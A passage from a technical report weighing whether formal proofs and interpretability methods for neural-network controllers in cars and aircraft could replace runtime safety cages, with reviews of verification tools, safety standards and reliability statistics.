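As safety evidence, though, the theorem is no stronger than local robustness, and the two are identical only when $S$ is empty. Each pixel added to $S$ must stay fixed, so a larger explanation means a weaker guarantee. When the car moves, the pixels in $S$ change and the theorem no longer applies, so it covers even less of what a moving camera sees than local robustness does.

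Computing time has fallen quickly. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which finds smaller sets in less time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) is faster still because it frees many pixels at once. Pixels that are irrelevant one by one can matter together, as the cameras do, so FAME uses linear bounds of the kind verifiers compute to put an upper limit on each pixel's worst effect, then adds up the limits. If the correct class leads by 0.5 and each of three pixels can reduce the lead by at most 0.2, FAME can safely free two of them but not all three. The table gives averages for small networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs.

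| Network | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME's sets are sufficient but not always minimal. Guaranteeing minimality for the last network takes 138 seconds per image. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper design, on CIFAR-10. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time differently, by starting from a much smaller version of the network and refining it as needed, while guaranteeing that the sets are sufficient for the original.

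Explanation methods may extend to larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a tool that computes linear bounds for VGG-16 and ResNet50, two large image classifiers. In the same experiments, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on VGG-16 and out of memory on ResNet50. But faster computation doesn't make an explanation useful to a reviewer. A list of 322 pixels is hard to interpret and applies to only one image.

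Formal explanations are more promising for controllers with few inputs, if $S$ fixes ranges instead of exact values and the remaining inputs can take any value. For the car-following network, one might then prove that the network brakes whenever the headway is under a second and the gap is closing, regardless of the car's own speed and acceleration. This would be valuable evidence, but a verifier would prove the same theorem from an ordinary specification. The explanation method could help by finding the rule when nobody had thought to write it down.

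### Putting the explanation in the car

Some explanations are working programs. A decision tree for the three sensors checks the radar, then one camera, then the other if necessary, and has four end points. Engineers can train a readable model like this from the start, or extract one from a neural network by fitting it to the network's outputs.

Boumazouza and colleagues note that a guarantee for a substitute model, such as the tree, may not hold for the original network. The manufacturer therefore has to either prove how much the two can differ or deploy the tree instead of the network.

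The lane-keeping controller of the previous section shows the difference. The network's output is always within 0.1 of $-0.5x$, so the simple formula is a good explanation of it. With the network in the car, the proof has to allow for the error of 0.1 and tolerates disturbances of up to 0.4. If engineers install the formula itself, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant as long as

$$0.5 + D \le 1$$

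and the car tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5. Nobody needs to verify a network any more.

A tree is nearly as easy to check. Each end point covers a box of inputs and gives one fixed command. For car following, a program can compare that command with the hardest braking the cage would require anywhere in the box, so a tree with 1,000 end points needs 1,000 short comparisons. Engineers still have to prove that the car stays safe over a series of commands, and the tree may drive less smoothly than the network. But a flaw in the extraction can't invalidate the proof, because the proof is about the tree that the car runs.

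Size limits this approach. The ACAS Xu researchers did the reverse, replacing a table with networks because the table was too big for the aircraft's computer. For camera images, a tree that branches on single pixels would be no easier to understand than a network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead presents an image classifier whose decisions can be traced to patches of the picture, and randomizing its weights does change the resulting maps. That makes them more trustworthy than maps from guided backpropagation, but knowing which patch mattered doesn't establish that the patch shows a pedestrian.

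A method can also replace only part of a network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) installs a symbolic program as a transformer's attention mechanism, then adjusts only the parameters that have no effect once the program is removed, so the rest of the network can't learn to do the task without the program. A solver can check whether the resulting part makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a declared domain. The paper does not claim to verify whole language models.

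### Understanding that shortens a proof

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal values to work out the algorithm it carries out. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero or to an average value, then comparing the outputs with those of the full network on a sample of inputs.

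Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked whether circuits that pass this test also stay faithful on inputs between the samples. They joined each circuit and its full network into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs for all small changes to the images. Only 9.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful for a network that processes images from a taxiing aircraft, and the highest figure was 46.5 per cent, for CIFAR-10 images. When the search used the verifier at every step, all the circuits stayed faithful and were only slightly larger. The average time rose from 0.01 to 180 seconds for the taxiing network, and from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10.

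A verified circuit could in principle support a safety claim. If its output is always within 0.1 of the network's, engineers can prove a property of the circuit with a margin of 0.1, and the property then holds for the network. But to prove this bound, the verifier has to analyse the circuit and the full network together, which is normally harder than analysing the network alone. The extra work is worthwhile only if the same circuit then helps to prove many properties. The guarantee also covers only small neighbourhoods of chosen images.

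Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an understanding of how a network works to shorten proofs about its performance. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention layer. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and get the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the networks.

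They found that one of the networks gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect. They used this description to build 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. For anything the description leaves out, they had to assume the worst possible value.

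One strategy reduces the inputs to simpler ones. For the sequence 50, 20, 7, 31, it considers only sequences that contain the largest number (50), the last number (31), and at most one of the others. The network is structured so that if it is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. Other strategies also use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number.

| Proof | Understanding used | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
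|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | none | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | separate paths through the network | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Best of the shorter proofs shown | also how attention grows with size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computing than trying every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. The shorter proof's bound is much looser. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that the simplified description fitted better, so the bound also measures how faithful the explanation is. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations.

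A proved accuracy of 95.31 per cent would not satisfy a safety target. It leaves about 787,000 sequences without a proof, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong. It is also an average that weights all inputs equally, whereas some traffic situations are more likely than others. Still, the method covers the entire input space of its task, unlike saliency maps or sufficient sets of pixels.

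The obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation describes each layer to within 0.01, and each layer can double the error it receives. The worst-case error $\varepsilon$ then grows as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{next}} = 2\,\varepsilon + 0.01$$

and after ten layers it reaches about 10.2. In practice the small errors probably cancel to a large extent, but a proof can't assume that without a reason, and there may be no short reason to find. Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with GPT-2, where they estimated errors from samples instead.

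Explanation methods have made slow progress since 2024. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Using the paper's explanation, a program proved a lower bound on accuracy near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for trying every input. An earlier published explanation of such networks gave a bound of 0 per cent every time. The program uses the explanation only as a hint, so a wrong explanation can produce a useless bound but never a false one. The explanation, like a trained barrier certificate, therefore doesn't have to be trusted.

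People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe activity across many layers of a network with one shared list of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. When the researchers trained the crosscoder to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, up from 10 per cent. They say the procedure is not yet practical for large models, but suggest that simpler features would make unusual activity easier to monitor, which would improve a cage rather than replace it.

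### Does verified behaviour need an explanation?

An engineer could object that if a proof shows that a controller never commands too little braking, the car is equally safe whether or not anyone understands why. Gross and colleagues' results support this objection, since their tightest bound came from the proof that used no understanding of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run the model instead of interpreting scores also supports it.

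For small controllers, an explanation seems to add nothing to the proof, apart from whatever a regulator may require, because the condition that the cage checks is already written down and the verifier can handle the network. An explanation could be more useful where the verifier can't finish the proof. Nobody can try every camera image, so a shorter proof based on understanding the network might be the only one possible.

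It is also weaker where the specification is incomplete. The properties that researchers proved for the ACAS Xu networks still allowed collisions. Someone who understood how a network treats the angle to the intruder might have predicted the collision in which the advice flipped at 180 degrees. But Bak and Tran found that collision by searching, without explaining the network, so an explanation method has to do better than a search with the same computing time.

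### Five requirements

An explanation method would first have to remain faithful to the model when someone intervenes. Passing Adebayo and colleagues' tests is a minimum, and Hadad and colleagues' results show that checking interventions on a sample of inputs is not enough. The explanation has to match the model's behavior for every input in the region where the safety case relies on it.

That region has to be the operational domain. Explanations of 1,000 photographs support claims about only those photographs, unless something connects them to the rest of the domain. For a controller, the domain can be a range for each measurement. For a camera, specifying the domain requires a definition of a pedestrian, which is missing, and the concept-based specifications described earlier don't supply one.

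A program must also be able to check the output, which can be either a property or a tighter bound on failures. A reviewer's sense of understanding the network does not count, as the edge-like saliency maps showed. The guarantee must still hold after retraining, or the manufacturer must be able to produce a new one automatically. The description of the maximum-finding network held for all 151 training runs, but the one for rearrangements held for little more than half.

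Finally, the method should predict failures before anyone has seen them. A proof guarantees behavior only under its assumptions, and successful predictions are the best sign that the explanation captures what happens when those assumptions don't hold.

| Method | Faithful under intervention | Covers the domain | Checkable result | Predicts failures | Survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
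| Attribution | partly | no | no | not shown | often not |
| Sufficient sets of pixels | proved, for small changes | no | yes, but weaker than local robustness | only near the given image | must be recomputed |
| Extracted model that replaces the network | not needed | yes, with few inputs | yes | the check locates unsafe commands | needs a new check |
| Verified circuits | proved, for small changes | no | yes, at high cost | not shown | must be recomputed |
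| Compact proofs | built into the bound | yes, on toy tasks | yes | not shown | from about half to all networks |

Of these methods, extraction is the most usable today for controllers small enough to replace. Among methods that keep the network, compact proofs come closest to meeting the requirements, but only on tasks where a computer can also try every input. No method in the table meets the requirements for a pedestrian detector.

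A fair test of prediction would give analysts the network and its explanation, but no failure data. They would list the conditions in which they expect the network to fail, and a separate team would then look for failures in all conditions. The share of failures outside the listed conditions corresponds to the share $m$ that a cage misses, so in the earlier example the analysts could overlook at most 1 failure in 1,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 failures, all of them predicted, or some 30 million hours of driving at the example's rate of $10^{-4}$ failures per hour. Simulation could supply the failures faster, if it produces the same kinds as the road. To avoid the listed conditions, a car would still need an input check that recognises them while driving.

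## What do safety standards and regulators accept today?

A manufacturer that has a proof about its network still has to convince an assessor, who works from published standards. Whether it can leave out the runtime cage depends on whether a learned function may carry a high integrity level without an independent monitor, and on how much credit a formal proof earns. None of the main standards for industry, road vehicles or aircraft clearly allows a learned function to carry that level without a monitor. Most don't clearly forbid it either, because they were written for software that people design line by line.

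### The general industrial standard

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety and defines SIL 1 to 4. For ordinary software, it highly recommends formal proof at SIL 4. It contains little about learned functions. One table entry advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but the entry predates today's neural networks and covers only that narrow use.

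The main attempt to fill the gap is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. As a technical report, it provides information rather than requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

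TR 5469 classifies a learned function by its role, called the usage level, and by how well engineers can assure it, called the technology class. Engineers can develop and review a Class I function under existing safety standards. For a Class II function, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For a Class III function, they cannot identify such methods.

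| Usage level | Role of the learned function | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions inside a safety system | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
| A2 | Inside a safety system, but makes no decisions (e.g. diagnosis) | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
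| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | existing standards | existing standards | existing standards |

The classification doesn't include SILs, so it doesn't settle whether a Class II function at level A1 may carry SIL 4, or what evidence that would take. It requires functions to stop learning before they go into use, except at level D.

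Removing a cage changes the usage level. The car-following network's cage is a separate safety function with no learned parts. With the cage in place, the network's errors only make the cage intervene more often, which is almost exactly the example TR 5469 gives for level C. Without the cage, the network itself has to keep the car from hitting the one in front, which is level A1. If a function is hard to test, TR 5469 also recommends redesigning the system so that the function's errors no longer create the risk, which brings it down to level C.

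A cage is not enough for a Class III network, though, because the table lists no known method for such a network at level C either. This is stricter than the argument for the simplex architecture, which would allow the guarded controller to be a random-number generator. An assessor might accept a fully guarded controller as level D, but level D requires that the controller have no impact on the safety function, and a controller that keeps triggering the cage arguably does have an impact.

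### What proof and explanation earn under TR 5469

A learned function can reach Class I if engineers analyse and verify its parameters after training, or extract and validate the knowledge in it. This would suit a small controller, because engineers could turn the network into a decision tree, as described earlier, and assess the tree like any other program. TR 5469 gives neural networks as the typical case in which the parameters are too complex for this, but a network with four inputs and a proved braking rule might be an exception.

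The text discusses formal proof only briefly, in its commentary on IEC 61508's verification techniques. It describes formal proof as possible to some degree but "hardly possible for the whole AI application", because of the size of the executable code. For the networks in the earlier sections, code size is a smaller obstacle than undecided units or missing specifications.

Where "absolute proof is not possible" for a core function, TR 5469 calls for engineers to derive an acceptable failure rate from the whole system's target and justify it. This suggests that a proof could replace some of the statistical evidence, but the text doesn't specify how much testing it would replace.

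Ordinary test measures may be even less useful for a network than the text suggests. IEC 61508 uses code coverage, which is how much of a program's code, including its branches, the tests have run. TR 5469 says this measure is less informative for deep networks, which typically have no branching statements. For the car-following network, a single test could run every line of code and reveal almost nothing about how the car behaves.

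The note on explainable AI agrees with much of the previous section. It says that a network whose behaviour people could explain completely would in theory count as Class I, but that demanding a sufficient explanation of every Class II system is impractical. It recommends heat maps for finding the causes of a decision, but warns that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

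### Three architectures, each with something beside the network

TR 5469 prefers an architecture that tolerates failures to one that relies only on improving the AI. It offers three designs and considers any one of them sufficient:

- a conventional backup, with a monitor that switches to it;
- a supervisor that keeps the network's commands within safe limits, which the text also calls a safety cage;
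- several learned functions whose outputs the system compares or combines.

None of the designs consists of a single network and a proof. A manufacturer could drop the cage and use redundant networks, but the system would still compare their outputs while running. Egawa and Mariani (2022) ranked the designs in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation of the 2022 draft, where redundant networks were for cases in which neither a backup nor safe limits exist. The published text dropped this condition.

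The text also notes that if a cage's limits are too tight, the network ends up imitating the limiter, which makes training it pointless. It suggests barrier functions, the technique behind the lane-keeping example, for vehicles and other systems that take time to respond. The monitor may use machine learning if engineers can justify its independence. The text lists ways to make redundant networks differ, such as separate teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. SMIRK's autoencoder would be hard to justify as independent because it shares its data and images with the pedestrian detector.

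A human supervisor is another option, but not always a safe one. For example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice might take over because the car seems to be driving too carefully.

### Criticism, and a successor on the way

Two experts from IFA, a German occupational-safety institute, criticised the draft classification in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. They objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. For example, a learned function that stops a conveyor belt and one that stops a train could both be at level A1.

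Their second objection is that the technology class depends only on whether existing standards can handle the function, even though the report exists because those standards don't address AI. If a committee published a suitable standard, a network could move from Class II to Class I without any change to its weights. They would have preferred a classification based on the risk factors that the report discusses elsewhere, such as complexity and explainability. The published version mentions those factors in a note but keeps the original class definitions. A manufacturer that wants to remove a cage therefore needs separate evidence that the network is safe enough, because its class doesn't establish that.

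The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to the project page of BSI, the British standards body, experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together because the general functional-safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. ISO/IEC deleted an earlier single-document project in May 2024, and the work now has several parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for learned functions inside safety functions and, separately, for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The committee thus expects both uses to continue. Engineers will have to apply it together with the existing safety standards for their field.

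Part 3 contains worked examples that could show whether the committee would accept a formally verified controller with no runtime monitor. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

### Road vehicles

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned function that estimates a battery's charge, explains how the three documents that apply to cars fit together. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function has no fault but isn't good enough, as when a pedestrian detector runs exactly as designed and still misses a pedestrian. It matters for systems with complex sensors such as cameras, LiDAR and radar. ISO/PAS 8800 adds the requirements specific to AI. The battery estimator needs only ISO 26262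 and ISO/PAS 8800, while SMIRK would need all three.

The arrangement described earlier, with a high ASIL for the cage and ordinary quality management for the network, relies on a rule in ISO 26262 called decomposition. The rule lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, either in this way or with ASIL B for both. If the manufacturer removes the cage, the network must meet the whole requirement.

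ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D but doesn't require it at any level. A proof that a network's code does the arithmetic correctly would fit this recommendation well. It wouldn't show whether the trained weights lead to safe driving, which ISO 26262 was never designed to assess.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, comes closest to addressing whether formal verification can replace a runtime cage. Under it, engineers pass AI-related safety requirements down from the vehicle to the AI system. If the system can't meet them, its developers report back, and the vehicle's designers may then have to change the safety concept, for instance by adding a cage. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* includes architectural measures to control failures, verification and validation techniques, and the evidence for a safety argument.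 It does not specify an ASIL above which a monitor is compulsory or an amount of proof that would make one unnecessary. The contents list published by ISO (2024) includes an example architecture for an AI system, which manufacturers need not copy.

A manufacturer could therefore argue for a learned function at a high ASIL without a cage, but it would have to build the argument itself and find an assessor who accepts it. The rules may become firmer. ISO (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal to split ISO/PAS 8800 into several parts, with the general requirements in Part 2. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists a separate ISO/IEC specification on verifying and validating AI systems that was still in development.

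### Aviation: proof counts, if the tool does

Aviation has the most explicit rules on formal proof. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Its supplement DO-333 lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, provided the method is sound and the manufacturer justifies every assumption. Some tests on the actual hardware are still necessary.

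DO-333 gives credit for proving that software meets its requirements. In ordinary avionics, engineers break each high-level requirement down into smaller ones until they can trace every line of code to a requirement. They can't trace the individual weights of a neural network this way. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that this process may not fully describe a function learned from data. A verifier can still prove the written properties, but DO-178C assumes that those properties cover everything the software is supposed to do.

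The program that produces the proof also needs approval. Under DO-178C, a manufacturer has to qualify a tool if it uses the tool's output to drop or automate a required step without checking that output. The companion document DO-330 defines five qualification levels, with TQL-1 the strictest. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one normally needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is Level A or B and the manufacturer also uses the tool's results to skip other work. A neural-network verifier whose results replace testing on such software could therefore need TQL-4.

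Proof certificates could make qualification much easier, because the manufacturer could qualify the small proof checker instead of the verifier. EASA applies the same principle to tools that use AI, which may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. By this reasoning, it wouldn't matter that an AI model had written the verifier. The certificates would still have to cover preprocessing, which PICID's do not.

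### EASA's guidance on learned functions

EASA set out its approach in Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024), which covers Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a person, and Level 2 applications, in which people and AI work as a team. The paper states that it is not yet definitive guidance, but EASA can apply it to a particular aircraft project through a certification review item, a record of the extra conditions the project has to meet. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency had already used its earlier concept papers this way.

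Issue 2 is more cautious about integrity levels than the automotive standards. It anticipates limits on applications whose learned components would carry assurance level A or B, the two highest. It also advises against lowering the assurance level of items within an AI-based system, which makes it harder to use the kind of reductions that ISO 26262 allows. EASA says this approach reflects current knowledge and that it will revisit the approach with experience.

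At lower levels, a monitor is not automatically required. The manufacturer first works through the objectives on AI assurance and explainability, then judges whether they reduce the risk enough or whether the system needs a further layer of protection, such as a monitor that can switch to a conventional backup. A strong proof could in principle lead the manufacturer to decide that no further layer is needed. No other provision in these texts comes closer to allowing evidence about the network to replace a cage.

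EASA's papers use "monitoring" in two senses. One is a safety cage, which acts during the flight. The other is the operational monitoring described in the 2026 conference paper, which tracks a system after it enters service and looks for declining performance, changed data, cyber threats and incidents. Operational monitoring can show that an assumption behind a proof no longer holds, but usually too late for the flight on which the assumption first failed. The paper also includes robustness testing and verification in its account of AI assurance, without mentioning formal proof.

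EASA reports in its roadmap that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some companies back towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit rules. This changes the technology to suit the standards, as does replacing a neural network with a decision tree.

Binding rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This version adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the person may be far away or not involved at all. Handing over to a pilot is no longer a dependable fallback at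 that level, so a cage would need an automatic fallback, and without a cage there would be nobody on board to correct the network.

### A trial of formal methods on a maintenance function

EASA has also tried out formal methods with the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Their 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), examines networks that estimate a mechanical component's remaining useful life from a series of sensor readings. Nobody has a formula for this, but engineers know enough physics to write down some properties that a sensible estimate should have.

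One is local robustness, which for a numerical estimate means that slightly changed readings $x'$ barely move it:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

Another is monotonicity. If a sign of wear such as vibration increases while everything else stays the same, the estimated life must not go up. The third kind is an if-then rule. If the readings lie in a given range, the estimate must lie in a corresponding range.

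These properties rule out different errors. A network that always outputs 100 hours satisfies robustness and monotonicity, but it violates an if-then rule that allows at most 20 hours when vibration is severe. A network could satisfy all three properties and still be wrong by 30 hours on an ordinary component, because the properties only limit the estimate.

The study proposed using formal methods to meet some of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, particularly those on the stability and robustness of the trained model. A manufacturer could then use proofs in place of some test evidence. This would be useful even for the many learned functions that can realistically be only partly specified. But the study's model produces an estimate for planning maintenance and doesn't control the aircraft, so the study is weak evidence about whether proof could replace a monitor on a flight control.

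### The United States

The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates functions that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, and it favours starting with less critical uses. It sets out principles but does not define a level of proof that would make a runtime monitor unnecessary. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use such a monitor to keep a complex aircraft function within safe bounds, so a manufacturer that keeps a runtime safety cage has a published method to follow.

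A joint European and American committee has been writing a process standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for certifying aeronautical products that use AI. Egawa and Mariani listed it as work in progress in 2022, and EASA still described it as under way in Issue 2 in March 2024. If the standard gives credit for proofs about trained networks, it could do for learned functions what DO-333 did for ordinary software.

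The National Academies' 2025 report is advisory, not a standard. It proposes a research agenda for making machine learning meet the demands of safety engineering. Its call for novelty detection supports keeping the input check, but is a weaker argument for keeping the output check on a small, fully proved controller.

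## How much evidence would justify removing a safety cage?

The standards do not specify how much evidence would make a runtime monitor unnecessary, so a manufacturer has to work it out from its own safety target, such as the $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour in the earlier example. The most direct evidence would be a long period of failure-free operation without the cage.

### Testing alone

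If a function fails dangerously at a constant rate of $p$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-pt}$. Testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$ once this chance has fallen to 5 per cent, which happens at

$$t = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A target of $10^{-7}$ failures per hour requires 30 million failure-free hours of evidence, or about 3,400 years for one car driving non-stop. The $10^{-9}$ expected of critical aircraft systems requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that uses the same arithmetic, in which SIL 1 requires 3 million failure-free hours and SIL 4 requires 3 billion.

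A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would shorten the wait to 300 days for 30 million hours, although 3 billion hours would still take 82 years. But even in those 300 days, all 10,000 cars would be driving without cages before there was enough evidence to justify removing them.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none for fast control systems. One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach an aircraft-grade target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

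Another idea is to run several independently written programs and compare their results. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ times per hour. But a year of testing without a joint failure shows only that the joint rate is below about $10^{-4}$ per hour, which is too weak to confirm the independence that the smaller number assumes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

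Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives one input a day and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input. It would need only about 16 months of testing to demonstrate a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it a probability of

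$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of surviving another $t$ hours. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore one half. Anyone who wants much more than this from a short test has to bring strong beliefs to it, and those beliefs need evidence of their own.

### What has changed since 1993

Computers have weakened part of the argument. A small controller that acts ten times a second takes about $10^{14}$ steps in 3 billion hours. If a processor core can simulate a million steps a second, a thousand cores can simulate them all in about 30 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is sound and whether the program that checks each result is correct. For a car, the simulation would also have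 to present rare situations about as often as real roads do.

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics themselves. The usual model assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every run, and they describe programs for which this is wrong. One mishandles 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault and fails the next day. They also point out that any change to the software restarts the count of fault-free hours. They prefer formal methods wherever feasible, backed by testing.

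Supporters of the statistical approach replied in the same journal. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) argues that the examples violate the model's own conditions. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) calls the calendar example a textbook mistake, because a proper test would sample all the dates on which the program will run. It also cites the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, where statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the main software-based protection system met its requirement of failing at most once in 1,000 demands.

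Sizewell B could use such a modest target because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. The same applies to a car. In the earlier example, a cage that misses 1 failure in 1,000 allows the function a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, which takes 30,000 hours to show. Removing the cage raises this to 30 million hours. (The 30,000 hours cover only the function, and the manufacturer would still have to test the two together, as explained earlier.)

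### What a proof adds, and where it stops

A proof rules out a stated kind of failure as long as the system stays in the verified domain and the proof really applies to it. If $r$ is the rate at which the system leaves that domain, $c$ the chance of harm each time it does, $q$ the probability that the proof does not apply, and $\lambda$ the failure rate in that case, the expected hazard rate is at most

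$$r\,c + q\,\lambda$$

Suppose the car leaves the verified domain once in 1,000 hours and 1 per cent of these exits cause harm. The first product is then $10^{-5}$ per hour, a hundred times the target, even if the proof is perfect. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the proof does not apply, for any of the reasons given earlier, and that the function would then fail $10^{-4}$ times per hour. This adds $10^{-6}$ per hour, ten times the target. Removing every doubt about the proof would lower the total by only 9 per cent, so in this example it would be better to work on reducing exits than on improving the verifier.

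To meet the target with half the allowance for each product, the car must leave the domain no more than once in 200,000 hours, and the chance that the proof does not apply must be no more than 1 in 2,000.

Daniels and Tudor provide some evidence about which doubts matter most. They report that no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements. But in some accidents the software did exactly what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would have been correct. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, one cause was a rule that delayed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear legs carried weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software correctly implemented a requirement to push the nose fully down after a sensor failure.

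The 1 per cent doubt also differs from an ordinary failure rate because all the cars share it. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have either no failures of this kind or about 4,000 a year, with around 11 expected on the first day. A large flaw is therefore easy to find by testing, so it is worth combining the two kinds of evidence.

### Combining a proof with failure-free operation

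Proofs and careful design mostly provide evidence about whether a system contains any fault. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that engineers should treat this as evidence for a probability of perfection, meaning the probability that the system will never fail in the way considered. If $q$ is the remaining doubt, the probability of perfection is $1 - q$.

Failure-free operation then reduces the harm that the remaining doubt can do. A flaw with a high failure rate would probably have shown itself during the test, and a flaw with a very low rate does little harm. The worst case lies between them, at a failure rate of $1/t$ after $t$ hours. For that flaw, the expected rate is at most

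$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,t}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. This follows from a theorem quoted by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The table shows how many failure-free hours are enough to bring the doubt about the proof down to its half of the allowance, $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour.

| Doubt before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
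|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4 million |
| 10% | 820,000 |
| 1% | 74,000 |
| 0.1% | 7,400 |

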